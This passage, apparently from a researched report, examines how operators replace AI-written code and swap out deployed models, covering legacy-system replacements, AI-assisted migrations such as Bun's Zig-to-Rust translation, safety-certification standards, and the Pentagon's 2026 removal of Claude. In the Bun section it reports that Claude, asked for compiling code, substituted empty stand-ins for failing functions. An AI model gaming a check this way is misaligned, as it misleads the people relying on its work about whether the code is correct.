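Code may stay unchanged for a year because it works well, because nobody uses it or, as Sawada and colleagues suggested, because developers avoid it. All three would produce the same survival curve.

*Will It Survive?* partly tests whether agents' code lasted only because its defects took longer to surface. If so, bug fixes should make up a much larger share of the eventual changes to agents' code than of changes to human code. The difference was small: bug fixes made up 35.6% of the commits that changed agents' code and 32.5% of those that changed human code. But the researchers classified these commits by keyword, and neither figure includes defects that nobody has found yet.

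Agents might also get the kind of work that rarely needs changing. The re-analysis found that lines in test files and newly created files last longer, and that the supervised agents write more of both. After adjusting for this and for each file's age and recent activity, the researchers still found that the supervised agents' code lasted longer when they ignored edits that only renamed or reformatted something, but the difference was no longer clear when they counted every edit.

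An operator could learn more from its own records than these researchers could from public ones. Logs from the live system show which functions run and how often. If an old function never runs, its age is not evidence of its quality, and the operator can probably delete it. For functions that do run, the operator can compare how many faults and outages engineers have traced to agents' code with how many they have traced to human code that is as old and runs as often.

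Fear of changing the code is harder to detect, but developers who have it may add checks around a component instead of correcting it, leave known faults unfixed for months, or abandon changes halfway. The operator could test for it by asking engineers to make similar small changes to agent-written and human-written components, without telling them which is which. If changes to the agents' code took twice as long and broke more tests, its long survival would be a warning that developers may be afraid to change it.

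Code that nobody has edited since it was merged is the easiest to revert as text, but reverting it could cause the most damage if people have avoided it because much of the system depends on it.

Open-source projects are also a poor guide to critical systems, where code may survive for years simply because every change needs weeks of tests and perhaps a regulator's approval. The code's age would then be even weaker evidence of its quality than it is in open-source projects.

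Slower change would keep more commits revertible. If someone edited the code from each commit only every 900 days, about 43% of the commits from the past five years would still revert cleanly, instead of 5%. But most of the code would still need rewriting, and the old commits that reverted cleanly would have had years to affect live records.

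## Replacing and recertifying long-lived systems

An operator that can no longer revert AI-written code has to replace it. Governments and banks have been replacing human-written systems for decades, so their experience is the natural baseline.

### What replacements cost before AI

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) keeps individual taxpayers' accounts in the Individual Master File, a system from the 1960s. National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems* reports that the agency abandoned one replacement project in 2009. It started another that year, but a key milestone slipped from 2014 to 2023, according to Nextgov's *A 60-year-old IRS IT system won't finish modernizing until 2030* (2021). The Congressional Research Service's *The IRS Technology Modernization Program* reports that the agency has spent billions of dollars on modernisation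 since the 1970s. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported that the IRS spent about $1.5 billion on 23 programmes in fiscal 2024 alone, then paused them in March 2025 to reconsider its priorities.

Michael Faulkender, a former acting head of the IRS, said in January 2026 that for 35 years the agency had been five years away from modernising its computers. The new target is 2028, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS IT overhaul set to finish by 2028, former official says*.

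Other agencies have had similar trouble. In 2019 GAO listed the ten federal systems that most needed modernising. By February 2025 agencies had finished three of them and expected one of the others to take until 2035, according to GAO's *Agencies Need to Plan for Modernizing Critical Decades-Old Legacy Systems*. After 2001 the Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records. It began a fourth in 2017 and had installed the new system at five medical centres by 2023, when it paused the work because clinicians and veterans said the system did not meet their expectations.

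GAO chose these systems because they were in the worst condition, so they make replacement look harder than it usually is. But even on GAO's longer 2019 list, agencies had finished work on only 28 of the 65 systems.

The British bank TSB completed its replacement much faster, with disastrous results. TSB had separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but still ran on Lloyds' computers. In December 2015 it began moving to a new version of its Spanish owner Sabadell's platform. The work involved more than 1,400 people and 70 suppliers, according to ITPro's *TSB bank fined £48 million over botched IT upgrade programme*. In April 2018 TSB moved most of its customers over a single weekend.

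The data arrived safely, but the platform failed immediately. Many of TSB's 5.2 million customers lost access to banking services, and the bank did not return to normal until December, according to the Bank of England. In February 2019, TSB put the cost at £330 million. Regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022.

According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), TSB planned to serve customers from two data centres at the same time and to test them together. Shortly before the move off Lloyds' platform, its IT staff accepted a supplier's proposal to test only one. Errors in how the two centres were set up to work together then cut customers off from the app and website, and TSB could not reverse the move.

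TSB's contract would have let it stay with Lloyds until 2024, so it could have moved more slowly. According to Tech Monitor, the law firm Slaughter and May investigated the failure and found that the board never properly discussed whether to move nearly everyone at once. Paul Pester, then chief executive, told the BBC that he and the board had not known about the reduced testing. Sabadell had previously moved several Spanish banks onto its platform, so this kind of migration can succeed.

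### Why a working system is hard to copy

Other programs come to rely on behaviour that a system's developers never promised. Programmers call this Hyrum's law, after Hyrum Wright, a Google engineer who observed that once a system has enough users, every behaviour they can observe will have somebody depending on it.

Suppose the invented payments system has always listed transfers in the order they arrived, although its documentation doesn't mention this. A bank's accounting program uses that order to match payments to invoices. If the new system sorts transfers by amount, it still meets its written specification, but the bank's books no longer balance. At the IRS, the master file interacts with hundreds of other applications, according to Government Executive (2026), and any of them could depend on undocumented behavior like this.

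Many old systems also have no complete specification. The code may not show whether a rule, such as the 4:30 p.m. limit on transfers in the earlier example, is deliberate, and the people who could explain it may have retired. The two tax systems on GAO's 2025 list use COBOL, a business programming language from 1959, and assembly language, which is close to the machine's own instructions. GAO notes that few people still have the skills to support these systems.

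The service has to keep running during the replacement, so the operator pays for two systems at once. When the IRS put off switching to a new processing engine until after the 2025 tax season, the delay alone was expected to cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The old system also keeps changing. Congress can amend tax law every year, and engineers then have to make each change in both systems.

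### The case that AI makes code more reversible

AI could ease several of these problems. If a model can rebuild a system in days, the old version hardly changes in the meantime, and an operator can practically correct a choice it made ten years ago. Sumner would never have translated Bun by hand, because that would have halted other improvements for a year.

The translation used about $165,000 of model time at list prices, or 31 cents per line of original code. At that rate, rewriting the payments system's 6.3 million AI-written lines would cost about $1.9 million in model time, a small fraction of what TSB or the IRS spent.

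Bun's existing tests were the main check on correctness. Sumner merged the new version only after it passed all of them on six combinations of operating system and processor, with no tests skipped or deleted. The Rust compiler was another check, because it rejects many memory errors that Zig allows, but it was not enough by itself. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, Claude replaced some of the failing functions with empty stand-ins, and he had to change its instructions.

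Even so, the new version introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since fixed. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages and registered a file while checking a condition. Rust leaves such checks out of the version users receive, so that version stopped registering the file, while the version developers use for testing worked correctly. TSB made a similar mistake on a larger scale when it tested a different setup from the one its customers would use.

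However, the Rust version of Bun fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release, so users would probably prefer the new version.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that agents and engineers together had completed one complex migration six times faster than engineers alone could have a year earlier. Jacobs quotes him in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* but doesn't report how the engineers checked the result.

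LeadDev's *Why AI is both the problem and the cure for legacy code* (2026) describes two more cases. monday.com, which sells work-management software, needed to break up a very large JavaScript program and expected this to take eight years. It built a tool called Morphex in which ordinary software chose the next piece to extract and an AI model did the extraction. Automated style checks, tests and code review followed each step, and the tool marked doubtful places for people to examine. The company finished in six months.

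Airbnb used a model to convert about 3,500 test files from one testing tool to another. The model converted 75% of the files in four hours and 97% after four more days of adjusting its instructions. People converted the rest by hand. The project took six weeks, compared with an estimate of a year and a half. Most of those six weeks went to work other than the bulk conversion.

| Project | Estimate without AI | Time taken | Main check | Who reported it |
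|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun | 1 year | 11 days to merging | Existing tests | Its creator, an Anthropic employee |
| Google migration | 6 times longer | Not given | Not given | Google's chief executive |
| monday.com | 8 years | 6 months | Style checks, tests and review | LeadDev, on the company's project |
| Airbnb | 1.5 years | 6 weeks | Automatic checks and retries at each step | LeadDev, on the company's project |

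All the estimates in the second column are guesses about work that nobody did. Anyone who has just finished a project quickly has a reason to overestimate how long the alternative would have taken. But even if monday.com overestimated the manual work by a factor of four, its migration would still have been four times faster than doing it manually.

The evidence from older languages is less complete. The consultancy Thoughtworks told LeadDev's readers that using AI to understand old code had become a "practical default", including for COBOL systems. This helps people find out what the code does, but it doesn't produce a finished replacement. Morgan Stanley said in 2025 that its own tool had processed 9 million lines of old code and, by the bank's estimate, saved its developers 280,000 hours. The tool describes the old code in plain English, and developers write the new version from that description,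 so their judgement is an important check.

The US military research agency DARPA is funding a programme called TRACTOR to automatically translate C, a language in which memory errors are common, into Rust. The programme combines language models with software that analyses how programs behave. The Rust compiler can then rule out many memory errors, but it can't detect, for example, that a translated program charges the wrong fee. DARPA's goal is code as good as a skilled Rust programmer would write, but there isn't yet evidence here that the tools can produce it.

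People who maintain the hardest systems are more doubtful. An IRS employee told Government Executive that managers were "shoving AI at us" because they believed it could convert old systems very quickly, even though staff did not yet have the right tools. This is one person's view, but the successful cases offer the least guidance for this kind of system.

### Checking that the new system does the same job

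An operator without a test suite like Bun's can build one from the old system's behaviour. Engineers run the old system on a large set of inputs and turn each input and its output into a test that the new system must pass. The programmer Michael Feathers popularised this method. The tests preserve mistakes as well as correct behaviour, which is useful at first because other programs may rely on the mistakes.

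A recording can miss rare cases. If one transfer in five million triggers a special rule, a random sample of a million transfers has only an 18% chance of including one. So engineers also choose inputs that exercise each branch of the code, and a model can help them find those inputs.

Differential testing goes beyond recorded cases. A program generates new inputs, sends each one to both the old and new systems, and reports any difference in the outputs. Nobody has to know the right answer in advance, so the program can try billions of odd combinations, such as a transfer of zero euros on February 29. When the outputs differ, a person has to decide which system is right. The test misses any fault the new system copied from the old one, because both produce the same output.

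This kind of comparison is valuable for AI-written code, which can run smoothly and still be wrong. Galiani, López and Sosa (2026), in *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, found that using an agent instead of a chatbot removed almost all failures in which a script stopped or left out a result, but only about half of those in which it ran and gave a wrong value. They studied statistical programs for economists, so the proportions may differ in a payments system.

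Before switching over, the operator can run both systems in parallel on live work. The old system makes the real payments while the new one calculates what it would have done. If the new system handles n transfers without a single mismatch, there is a simple upper limit on how often it differs from the old one:

upper limit on the mismatch rate, with 95% confidence ≈ 3 ÷ n

At a million transfers an hour, a month of running the old and new systems in parallel covers 720 million transfers. If their results never differ, the operator can be 95% confident that they would differ on fewer than one transfer in 240 million. This assumes that future transfers resemble those in the trial. A month in spring doesn't test the routines that close the accounts in December, so an operator may need a full year. The new system must also be unable to send real money during the trial, so engineers have to simulate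 the replies it would get from other banks.

Replacing a system piece by piece reduces the damage if these checks miss something. Engineers put a small program in front of the old system that directs each request to either the old or the new code. In a banking system, they might move balance enquiries first, then domestic transfers, and finally international ones. If one piece fails, they send its traffic back to the old system. The US aviation regulator's investments in modernising air traffic control average more than 12 years, and GAO attributes this partly to a failure to divide projects into manageable segments.

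Replacing a system in pieces takes extra work, because the old and new parts have to share data and engineers have to build temporary connections between them. Sumner translated all of Bun at once to avoid such temporary code, which was reasonable because Bun's users could easily keep the previous version. For a bank, being able to go back is usually worth the extra work.

The strongest check is a formal proof, a mathematical argument that the new program behaves as specified for every possible input, not just the ones tested. Producing one by hand takes a great deal of work. A proof published in 2009 for seL4, a small operating-system core, covered about 8,700 lines of C and took about 20 person-years, including the development of methods that later projects could reuse.

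AI may reduce this cost sharply. A separate, fairly small program can check each step of a proof, so the operator doesn't need to trust the model that found it. But people still have to make sure the specification is right. If it gives the wrong daily transfer limit, a valid proof will show only that the software enforces that limit.

### How much cheaper code can save

Models have reduced the cost of rebuilding far more clearly than the other costs of a replacement. Suppose, as an invented example, that a replacement costs 30 units: 2 for locating the code, 5 for understanding it, 10 for rebuilding it, 9 for verifying it and 4 for switching over. Even if models made rebuilding free, the replacement would still cost 20 units.

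| Effect of AI | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 0% |
| Rebuilding becomes ten times cheaper | 21 | 30% |
| Rebuilding becomes free | 20 | 33% |
| Rebuilding becomes ten times cheaper; understanding and verifying cost half as much | 14 | 53% |

If only rebuilding gets cheaper, the general formula is

saving = p × (1 − 1/s)

where p is rebuilding's share of the total cost and s is how many times cheaper it becomes. However large s gets, the saving can't exceed p. Computer engineers know this reasoning as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who applied it to the speed of computers in 1967.

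The formula helps explain why Bun's translation went so well. Its developers knew the program, already had the tests and needed no regulator's approval, so rebuilding was most of the work. If rebuilding was 90% of the cost, making it ten times cheaper would save 81% of the total. At the IRS, where few people understand the old code and hundreds of applications depend on it, rebuilding is probably a much smaller share of the cost. To save a lot there, an operator should use AI to understand and test the old system as well as to write the new one.

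Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar limit in ordinary software development. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The effects below are for developers who had adopted code completion, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone.

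| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases, the numbered versions that developers package for users, rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the work people still do at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases.

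They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and the human work that follows is 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for a lack of the other. At zero, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. As it increases, they become easier to swap. For a single stage in which both count equally (a simplifying assumption), 0.25 gives

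output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here A is the amount of AI-assisted work that arrives and H is the human work available to finish it, and both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 while H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even if A became infinite, output would be only 26% above its starting level. Once A reaches 2.8, more code adds almost nothing to output unless people can also review more of it or hand some of the reviewing to a model.

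The study doesn't directly measure replacement projects, and it doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, which includes most banking systems. Releases also vary in size, so a 30% increase in releases could reflect a much larger increase in improvements. But the study also found more new apps across four app marketplaces without any increase in total use, which makes it less likely that the release count misses a very large gain.

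### What a change triggers in a certified system

Verifying code for aircraft, industrial machinery and medical devices includes satisfying a regulator or an independent assessor. The main standards were written for human programmers, but they also apply to AI-written code.

Aviation authorities accept the 2011 standard DO-178C as a way to show that aircraft software is fit to fly. It sorts software into five levels by how much harm a failure could do. Developers must meet 71 objectives for Level A, which covers software whose failure could cause a crash, and 26 for Level D, which covers minor failures. They must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it.

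At level A, developers must also show that every condition in a decision can affect the outcome by itself. For example, if a warning sounds when the aircraft is low and its wheels are up, they need at least three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the first false, and one with only the second false. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests.

When developers change approved software, they have to work out which requirements, code and tests the change affects and repeat the verification for those parts. Correcting a constant may affect very little. Translating the software into another programming language replaces all the source code, so the team has to review all of it and repeat the analysis of how well the tests cover it, though they may be able to keep the higher-level requirements and many tests.

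A companion standard, DO-330, covers the tools that developers use. A tool needs its own qualification if it replaces a required step and nobody verifies its output. A team can therefore use an unqualified coding model to draft level A software, provided the team verifies the code as thoroughly as human-written code. To skip that verification, the team would have to qualify the model to a standard about as strict as level A. This seems infeasible today for a large language model, which has no detailed design linking each requirement to a part of the model. In aviation, then, AI can make drafting cheaper without removing most of the checking.

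Industrial safety systems, such as those that shut down a chemical plant in an emergency, commonly follow IEC 61508, which has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the strictest. Before changing the software, engineers have to analyse how the change could affect safety and then return to the appropriate stage of development. For levels 3 and 4, the standard highly recommends revalidating the whole system, even if the change is small.

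IEC 61508 classifies development tools by the harm they could do. A text editor is in the lowest class, while a compiler is in the highest because it can put a fault directly into the running program. A coding model whose output goes into the product seems closer to a compiler, although the 2010 edition predates such models. The standard also advises against using AI to correct faults in a running safety system at safety integrity levels 2 to 4, but this advice doesn't cover AI that helps to write the system.

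Medical software follows IEC 62304. Class C, one of the standard's three classes, covers software that could contribute to death or serious injury. Manufacturers have to assess each change for new risks and repeat any development and testing it affects. The standard's category of "software of unknown provenance" includes earlier software without adequate development records. AI-written code could fall into this category if the manufacturer kept no records of how the model produced it. The manufacturer would then have to assess the risks without knowing how the code was developed.

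In the United States, many devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compares a device with one already on sale. The manufacturer needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer's answers. IEC 62304 has no equivalent of DO-330, so manufacturers check their development tools under their general quality rules.

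### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

Regulators have focused on AI models that run inside products. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency proposed detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in aviation and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers machine-learning systems that assist people or work with them. It doesn't give developers a shortcut for certifying ordinary aircraft code written by a language model.

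The FDA has made some changes to AI-enabled devices easier. Guidance it reissued in August 2025 explains how a manufacturer can submit a plan for future changes together with the device. The plan has to describe the changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they bring. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission. A plan for updating a model probably wouldn't cover removing it, unless the manufacturer had planned for that.

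In September 2025 the FDA published final guidance that lets device manufacturers match the amount of testing to the risk for software they use in production and quality control. This may make some AI tools easier to adopt, but it doesn't relax the requirements for code inside the device.

### Approval slows entry and exit

Certification rules slow the entry of AI-written code into critical systems, so operators have less of it to reverse, but they also slow its removal. Suppose an aircraft manufacturer needs 18 months to get a new component approved. If it loses trust in the model that wrote the component, it may need another 18 months to get a replacement approved. In the meantime, it has to restrict the system, switch it off, or keep running code it no longer trusts.

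The Boeing 737 MAX, which ran human-written software, is an example of how long recertification can take. Authorities grounded the aircraft in March 2019 after two crashes in which a flight-control function repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US regulator let it fly again 20 months later, after Boeing revised the software. The work also included changes to wiring and pilot training, so software approval accounts for only part of the delay.

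Going back to an already approved version can be much quicker than replacing or recertifying a system. In November 2025 Airbus warned that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer on about 6,000 A320-family aircraft. Most needed only an earlier version of the software, and within days fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the fix. An operator that adds AI-written code to a certified system should therefore keep the last approved version ready to install, along with the equipment and data it needs. This works only while the old version is still compatible with the rest of the system.

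If the operator has no earlier version to return to, a regulator can review the replacement sooner but can't safely certify it without evidence. That evidence is most important when the operator distrusts the old code, because another model may have written the new code.

### Replacing the code but not the dependence

Rewriting code with AI can remove one model's code, but the new code is still AI-written. Suppose the payments operator loses trust in the model that wrote 6.3 million of its lines and has a different supplier's model rewrite them. If the new code is the same length, the AI-written share stays at 39%. The rewrite removes the first model's flaws but may introduce the second model's. The operator's engineers won't necessarily understand the system any better, so they may need a model for the next rewrite too.

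Sumner read much of the new code himself, and he argues that his team can still maintain Bun because the Rust version closely follows the Zig version they knew. That is a good reason to translate code faithfully before improving it, but it helps only if somebody understood the original. His team has set up a program that searches Bun for faults around the clock and sends those it finds to Claude, which proposes corrections for people to review. Bun can run without Claude, but Claude now does part of its maintenance every day.

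## Taking a running model out of a system

An operator that removes a model from a system that depends on it at runtime usually has to replace it with another model, ordinary software or staff who do the work by hand, or else give up the function. Most of the evidence concerns swapping one model for another, and the best-documented case is the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026.

### How a system comes to rest on one model

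An engineer can often switch a program to another supplier's model by changing a few lines, because the program sends text to the model and receives text back. Most of the work of replacing a model comes from everything that people have adjusted to the old model's behaviour.

Suppose the payments operator uses a model to help detect fraud. Ordinary software picks out 10,000 unusual transfers an hour, and the model gives each one a score from 0 to 100. The system holds any transfer that scores above 80 until a person checks it. The old model scores 600 transfers an hour above 80, enough work for 30 people who each check 20 an hour. A new model might be better at telling fraud from honest payments but give higher scores in general, so 1,500 transfers an hour score above 80. The operator would then need 75 people, or the backlog would grow by 900 transfers an hour. Raising the threshold would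 fix this, but engineers need results from many real transfers to find the right value.

Prompts, the written instructions that a program sends to a model, cause similar trouble. Engineers usually revise a prompt by trial and error until the model does what they want, so the wording suits that model. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) changed only details such as spacing and punctuation, and one model's accuracy on a task moved by up to 76 percentage points. Formats that worked well for one model were often a poor choice for another. Newer models are probably less sensitive, but an operator may have hundreds of prompts to check.

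The program also has to read the model's answer. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same 50 programming problems to two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had released three months apart. The share of answers that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the newer version put formatting marks around its code. A program that ran the answers directly would have failed on these marks, which a person would have ignored.

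Many systems let the model use tools, such as a function that looks up an account. A different model may call the same tools in another order, call them more often or fill in a field differently. An operator that has fine-tuned the old model, meaning trained it further on the operator's own examples, usually can't transfer the result to another supplier's model. It has to repeat the training, which it can do only if somebody kept the examples.

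Even the tests may depend on the old model. Engineers often build an evaluation set, a collection of cases with known answers, from mistakes they saw the old model make in use. This set catches those mistakes well but may not include any that the new model makes.

Some models also have users whom nobody recorded. The fraud model might write a one-sentence reason for each score, and another department might have begun copying those sentences into its monthly report to the regulator. The engineers who run the model wouldn't know about the report until it came out wrong.

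Engineers met this problem before language models existed. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley and colleagues at Google called it the "Changing Anything Changes Everything" principle. They were describing models that combine many inputs, where changing one input alters the influence of all the others. They also warned about unrecorded users and about corrections that engineers add to fix a model's errors. If the old model reads 03/04 as March 4 when the customer meant April 3, an engineer may add a step that swaps the day and the month. A better model would read the date correctly, and the added step would then make it wrong.

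### The steps of a swap

The operator first lists every place where the model runs. Engineers can search the code for the supplier's name, look for its addresses in network logs and check invoices. They also have to ask other suppliers, because a purchased product may call the model without showing it. Some teams find unrecorded users by briefly switching a service off and waiting for complaints, but this is too risky for most critical systems.

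Engineers then connect the substitute and adapt the prompts, tools and thresholds to it. This is easier if the system has a software layer that translates between the program and any of several models. The layer can handle differences in format, but it can't detect a change in what a score of 80 means.

Re-testing is harder than it sounds, because a better average can hide new failures. Suppose the old model judges 90% of cases correctly and the new one 92%. If their errors are independent,

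cases that newly go wrong = old accuracy × new error rate = 0.90 × 0.08 = 7.2%

Another 9.2% of cases change from wrong to right, so the net gain is two percentage points. But the system now gets one case in 14 wrong that it used to get right, and some users will have learned to rely on those answers. *MUSCLE* (Echterhoff et al., 2024) found such reversals even when the old and new models were fine-tuned in the same way.

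Small test sets can't show which model is better. With these numbers, a test on 1,000 cases would measure the difference to within about 2.5 points either way, so a true gain of two points could look like a loss. With 10,000 cases the margin falls to about 0.8 points, but each case needs a known correct answer.

Next, whoever is responsible for the system's safety or security has to approve the new version, and in a regulated product the change may trigger recertification. The Pentagon does this even when it upgrades from one version of Claude to the next, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A supplier can't patch a model the way it patches ordinary software, so a new model replaces the old one completely. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model's security and evaluate it before approving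 it. Evaluators give it prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with baseline results and people's answers. The Pentagon therefore already had a procedure for judging a new model when it had to remove Claude, although changing suppliers involves more than upgrading.

The operator can then run both models in parallel, as with any other replacement. Automatic comparison works for scores but not for written summaries, because two models rarely word an answer identically. People have to sample the summaries and judge them.

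Finally, the operator switches to the replacement, preferably in stages and with the old model ready in case something goes wrong. The old model can serve as a fallback only if the supplier still offers it and the operator is still allowed to use it. If a government has banned the supplier, the operator can't switch back after the ban's deadline.

### The order to remove Claude

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. It was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and in July 2025 its developer, Anthropic, won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. During the talks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly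 offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

On February 27, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, and he barred military contractors from any commercial activity with it. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, as the Pentagon was beginning to remove Anthropic's model.

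Civilian agencies moved fastest. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the order, and the Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The speed suggests that staff there used Claude mainly as a separate tool that an administrator could switch off. But the Department of Health and Human Services ordered an inventory only after deciding to disable Claude, telling staff on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

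Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, gave the instructions in a memo. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* dates it March 6, while the California court dates it March 5. Commanders had 180 days, until early September, to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same time to stop using the products on defence work.

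Only Davies could grant an exemption. A unit had to show that its work was critical to a mission and directly supported national security, that it had no viable alternative, and that it had a plan to limit the risk. Contracting officers had 30 days to notify suppliers, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic can still be used by Trump's Pentagon*. Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, expected "a flurry of waiver requests". The number of units that applied and the number that succeeded would be good evidence of where Claude was hardest to replace, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published either.

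### Resistance, substitutes and certificates

In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report carried by Military Times. Many were reluctant to give Claude up because they thought it was better than the alternatives. One contractor complained that xAI's model Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff delayed the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the dispute would be settled before the deadline. Some contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

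These delays had little to do with technology. An operator that expects a ban to end has good reason to do as little irreversible work as possible, so the time it takes is weaker evidence of how hard the removal was.

Other complaints were about real losses. Developers who changed models would lose agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One official said that staff had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel for some work that Claude used to do, including searching large datasets. People could therefore still do at least some of the work without a model, but nobody has published measurements of how much slower they were or how many mistakes they made.

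Joe Saunders, chief executive of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certification could take 12 to 18 months where a new system replaced an existing one. According to the department, the whole removal took just over seven months. Saunders may have been too pessimistic, the department may have hurried its approvals, or most units may have changed the model inside an already approved system, which should take less time than certifying a new one.

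The most important of these systems was Maven Smart System, which the data-analysis company Palantir runs for the Pentagon. Analysts use it to organise satellite images, drone footage and other intelligence, and to identify possible targets. Two people told Reuters that Maven used prompts and workflows that developers had built with Claude Code, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

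By June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Substitutes were available unusually early. OpenAI announced a deal for classified networks within hours of the ban, according to guidance from the law firm Taft, *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026).

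Meanwhile the department had to find out where its contractors used Claude, and it did this largely by asking them. Mayer Brown's *DoW's Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026) describes requests in July that differed in scope, deadline and wording, even between offices of the same agency. Some contractors only had to tick a box, though at least one form was so badly worded that a contractor could arguably tick either of its two boxes. Others had to answer for their own use of Claude, their products, their subcontractors and their future plans, and to sign under a law that makes false statements a crime. Large contractors wrote their own versions for their suppliers, so one company could receive several different forms in a week.

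An inventory built from suppliers' answers will be wrong if any one of those answers is wrong. If a contractor has 20 suppliers and each independently has a 95% chance of answering correctly, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36%. The suppliers also depend on their own suppliers, and some may not know that a tool they bought uses Claude.

### The court cases

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to challenge him in two courts. One law covers purchases for national security systems. A judge in California suspended the designation under that law in March, and on August 27 she ruled that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. The designation under the other law, a 2018 law on federal supply chains, remained in force throughout, so the removal could continue.

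On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation 2–1. Under the 2018 law, a supplier can be a risk if it may "manipulate" how a product works, even with good intentions. The majority found that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only hostile or deceptive acts. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slower and more expensive review of each system.

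If the department removes Claude entirely, it doesn't have to decide which uses are dangerous, but it still has to find every use and replace Claude even in the harmless ones. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) points out that the ruling doesn't ban Claude across the government. The government has also acknowledged that contractors may use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

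On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). A win for Anthropic would not oblige the department to take Claude back. The California judge accepted that the department may choose its own AI supplier.

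### Conflicting accounts of how it went

On September 10, about a week after the memo's deadline, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the move away from Claude on classified systems was complete. He said that Maven had switched "months ago" and that the rest would follow by the end of September, and he called the transition "great". According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), he also said that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either.

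On October 5, 220 days after Trump's order and about a month after the memo's deadline, the department told the BBC that it "has ceased the use of Anthropic products". Six days later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said on television that the Pentagon had replaced Claude without any operational impact. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) lists the substitutes Sankar named, including models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as models anyone can download, such as Nvidia's Nemotron.

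Several people told the BBC, however, that the department had still been using Claude the week before the statement, for research, intelligence work and operations against Iran, according to a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline. They included former officials and contractors who had worked closely with the Pentagon on AI. Several also described Claude as part of Maven, the system that Michael said had changed over months earlier. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, said the delay showed that such models are "not just plug and play".

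Both sides may be partly right. Maven might have used another model by default while some units could still choose Claude, or Palantir might have changed its main functions first and left smaller workflows until later. Michael also didn't say what he was counting when he said "about 90%". If 90 of 100 systems have moved, the last ten may still take half of the work, because people tend to leave the hardest until the end.

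People on both sides had an interest in how the removal was described, so their interests don't settle whose account is right. Michael had led the dispute with Anthropic and would have looked bad if the removal had gone badly. Palantir sells Maven, and Sankar said the ability to switch models was driving his company's commercial growth. Contractors who had built their work around Claude had reasons to stress how hard it was to replace. The BBC's sources were mostly anonymous, but their account prompted the department to announce that it had stopped.

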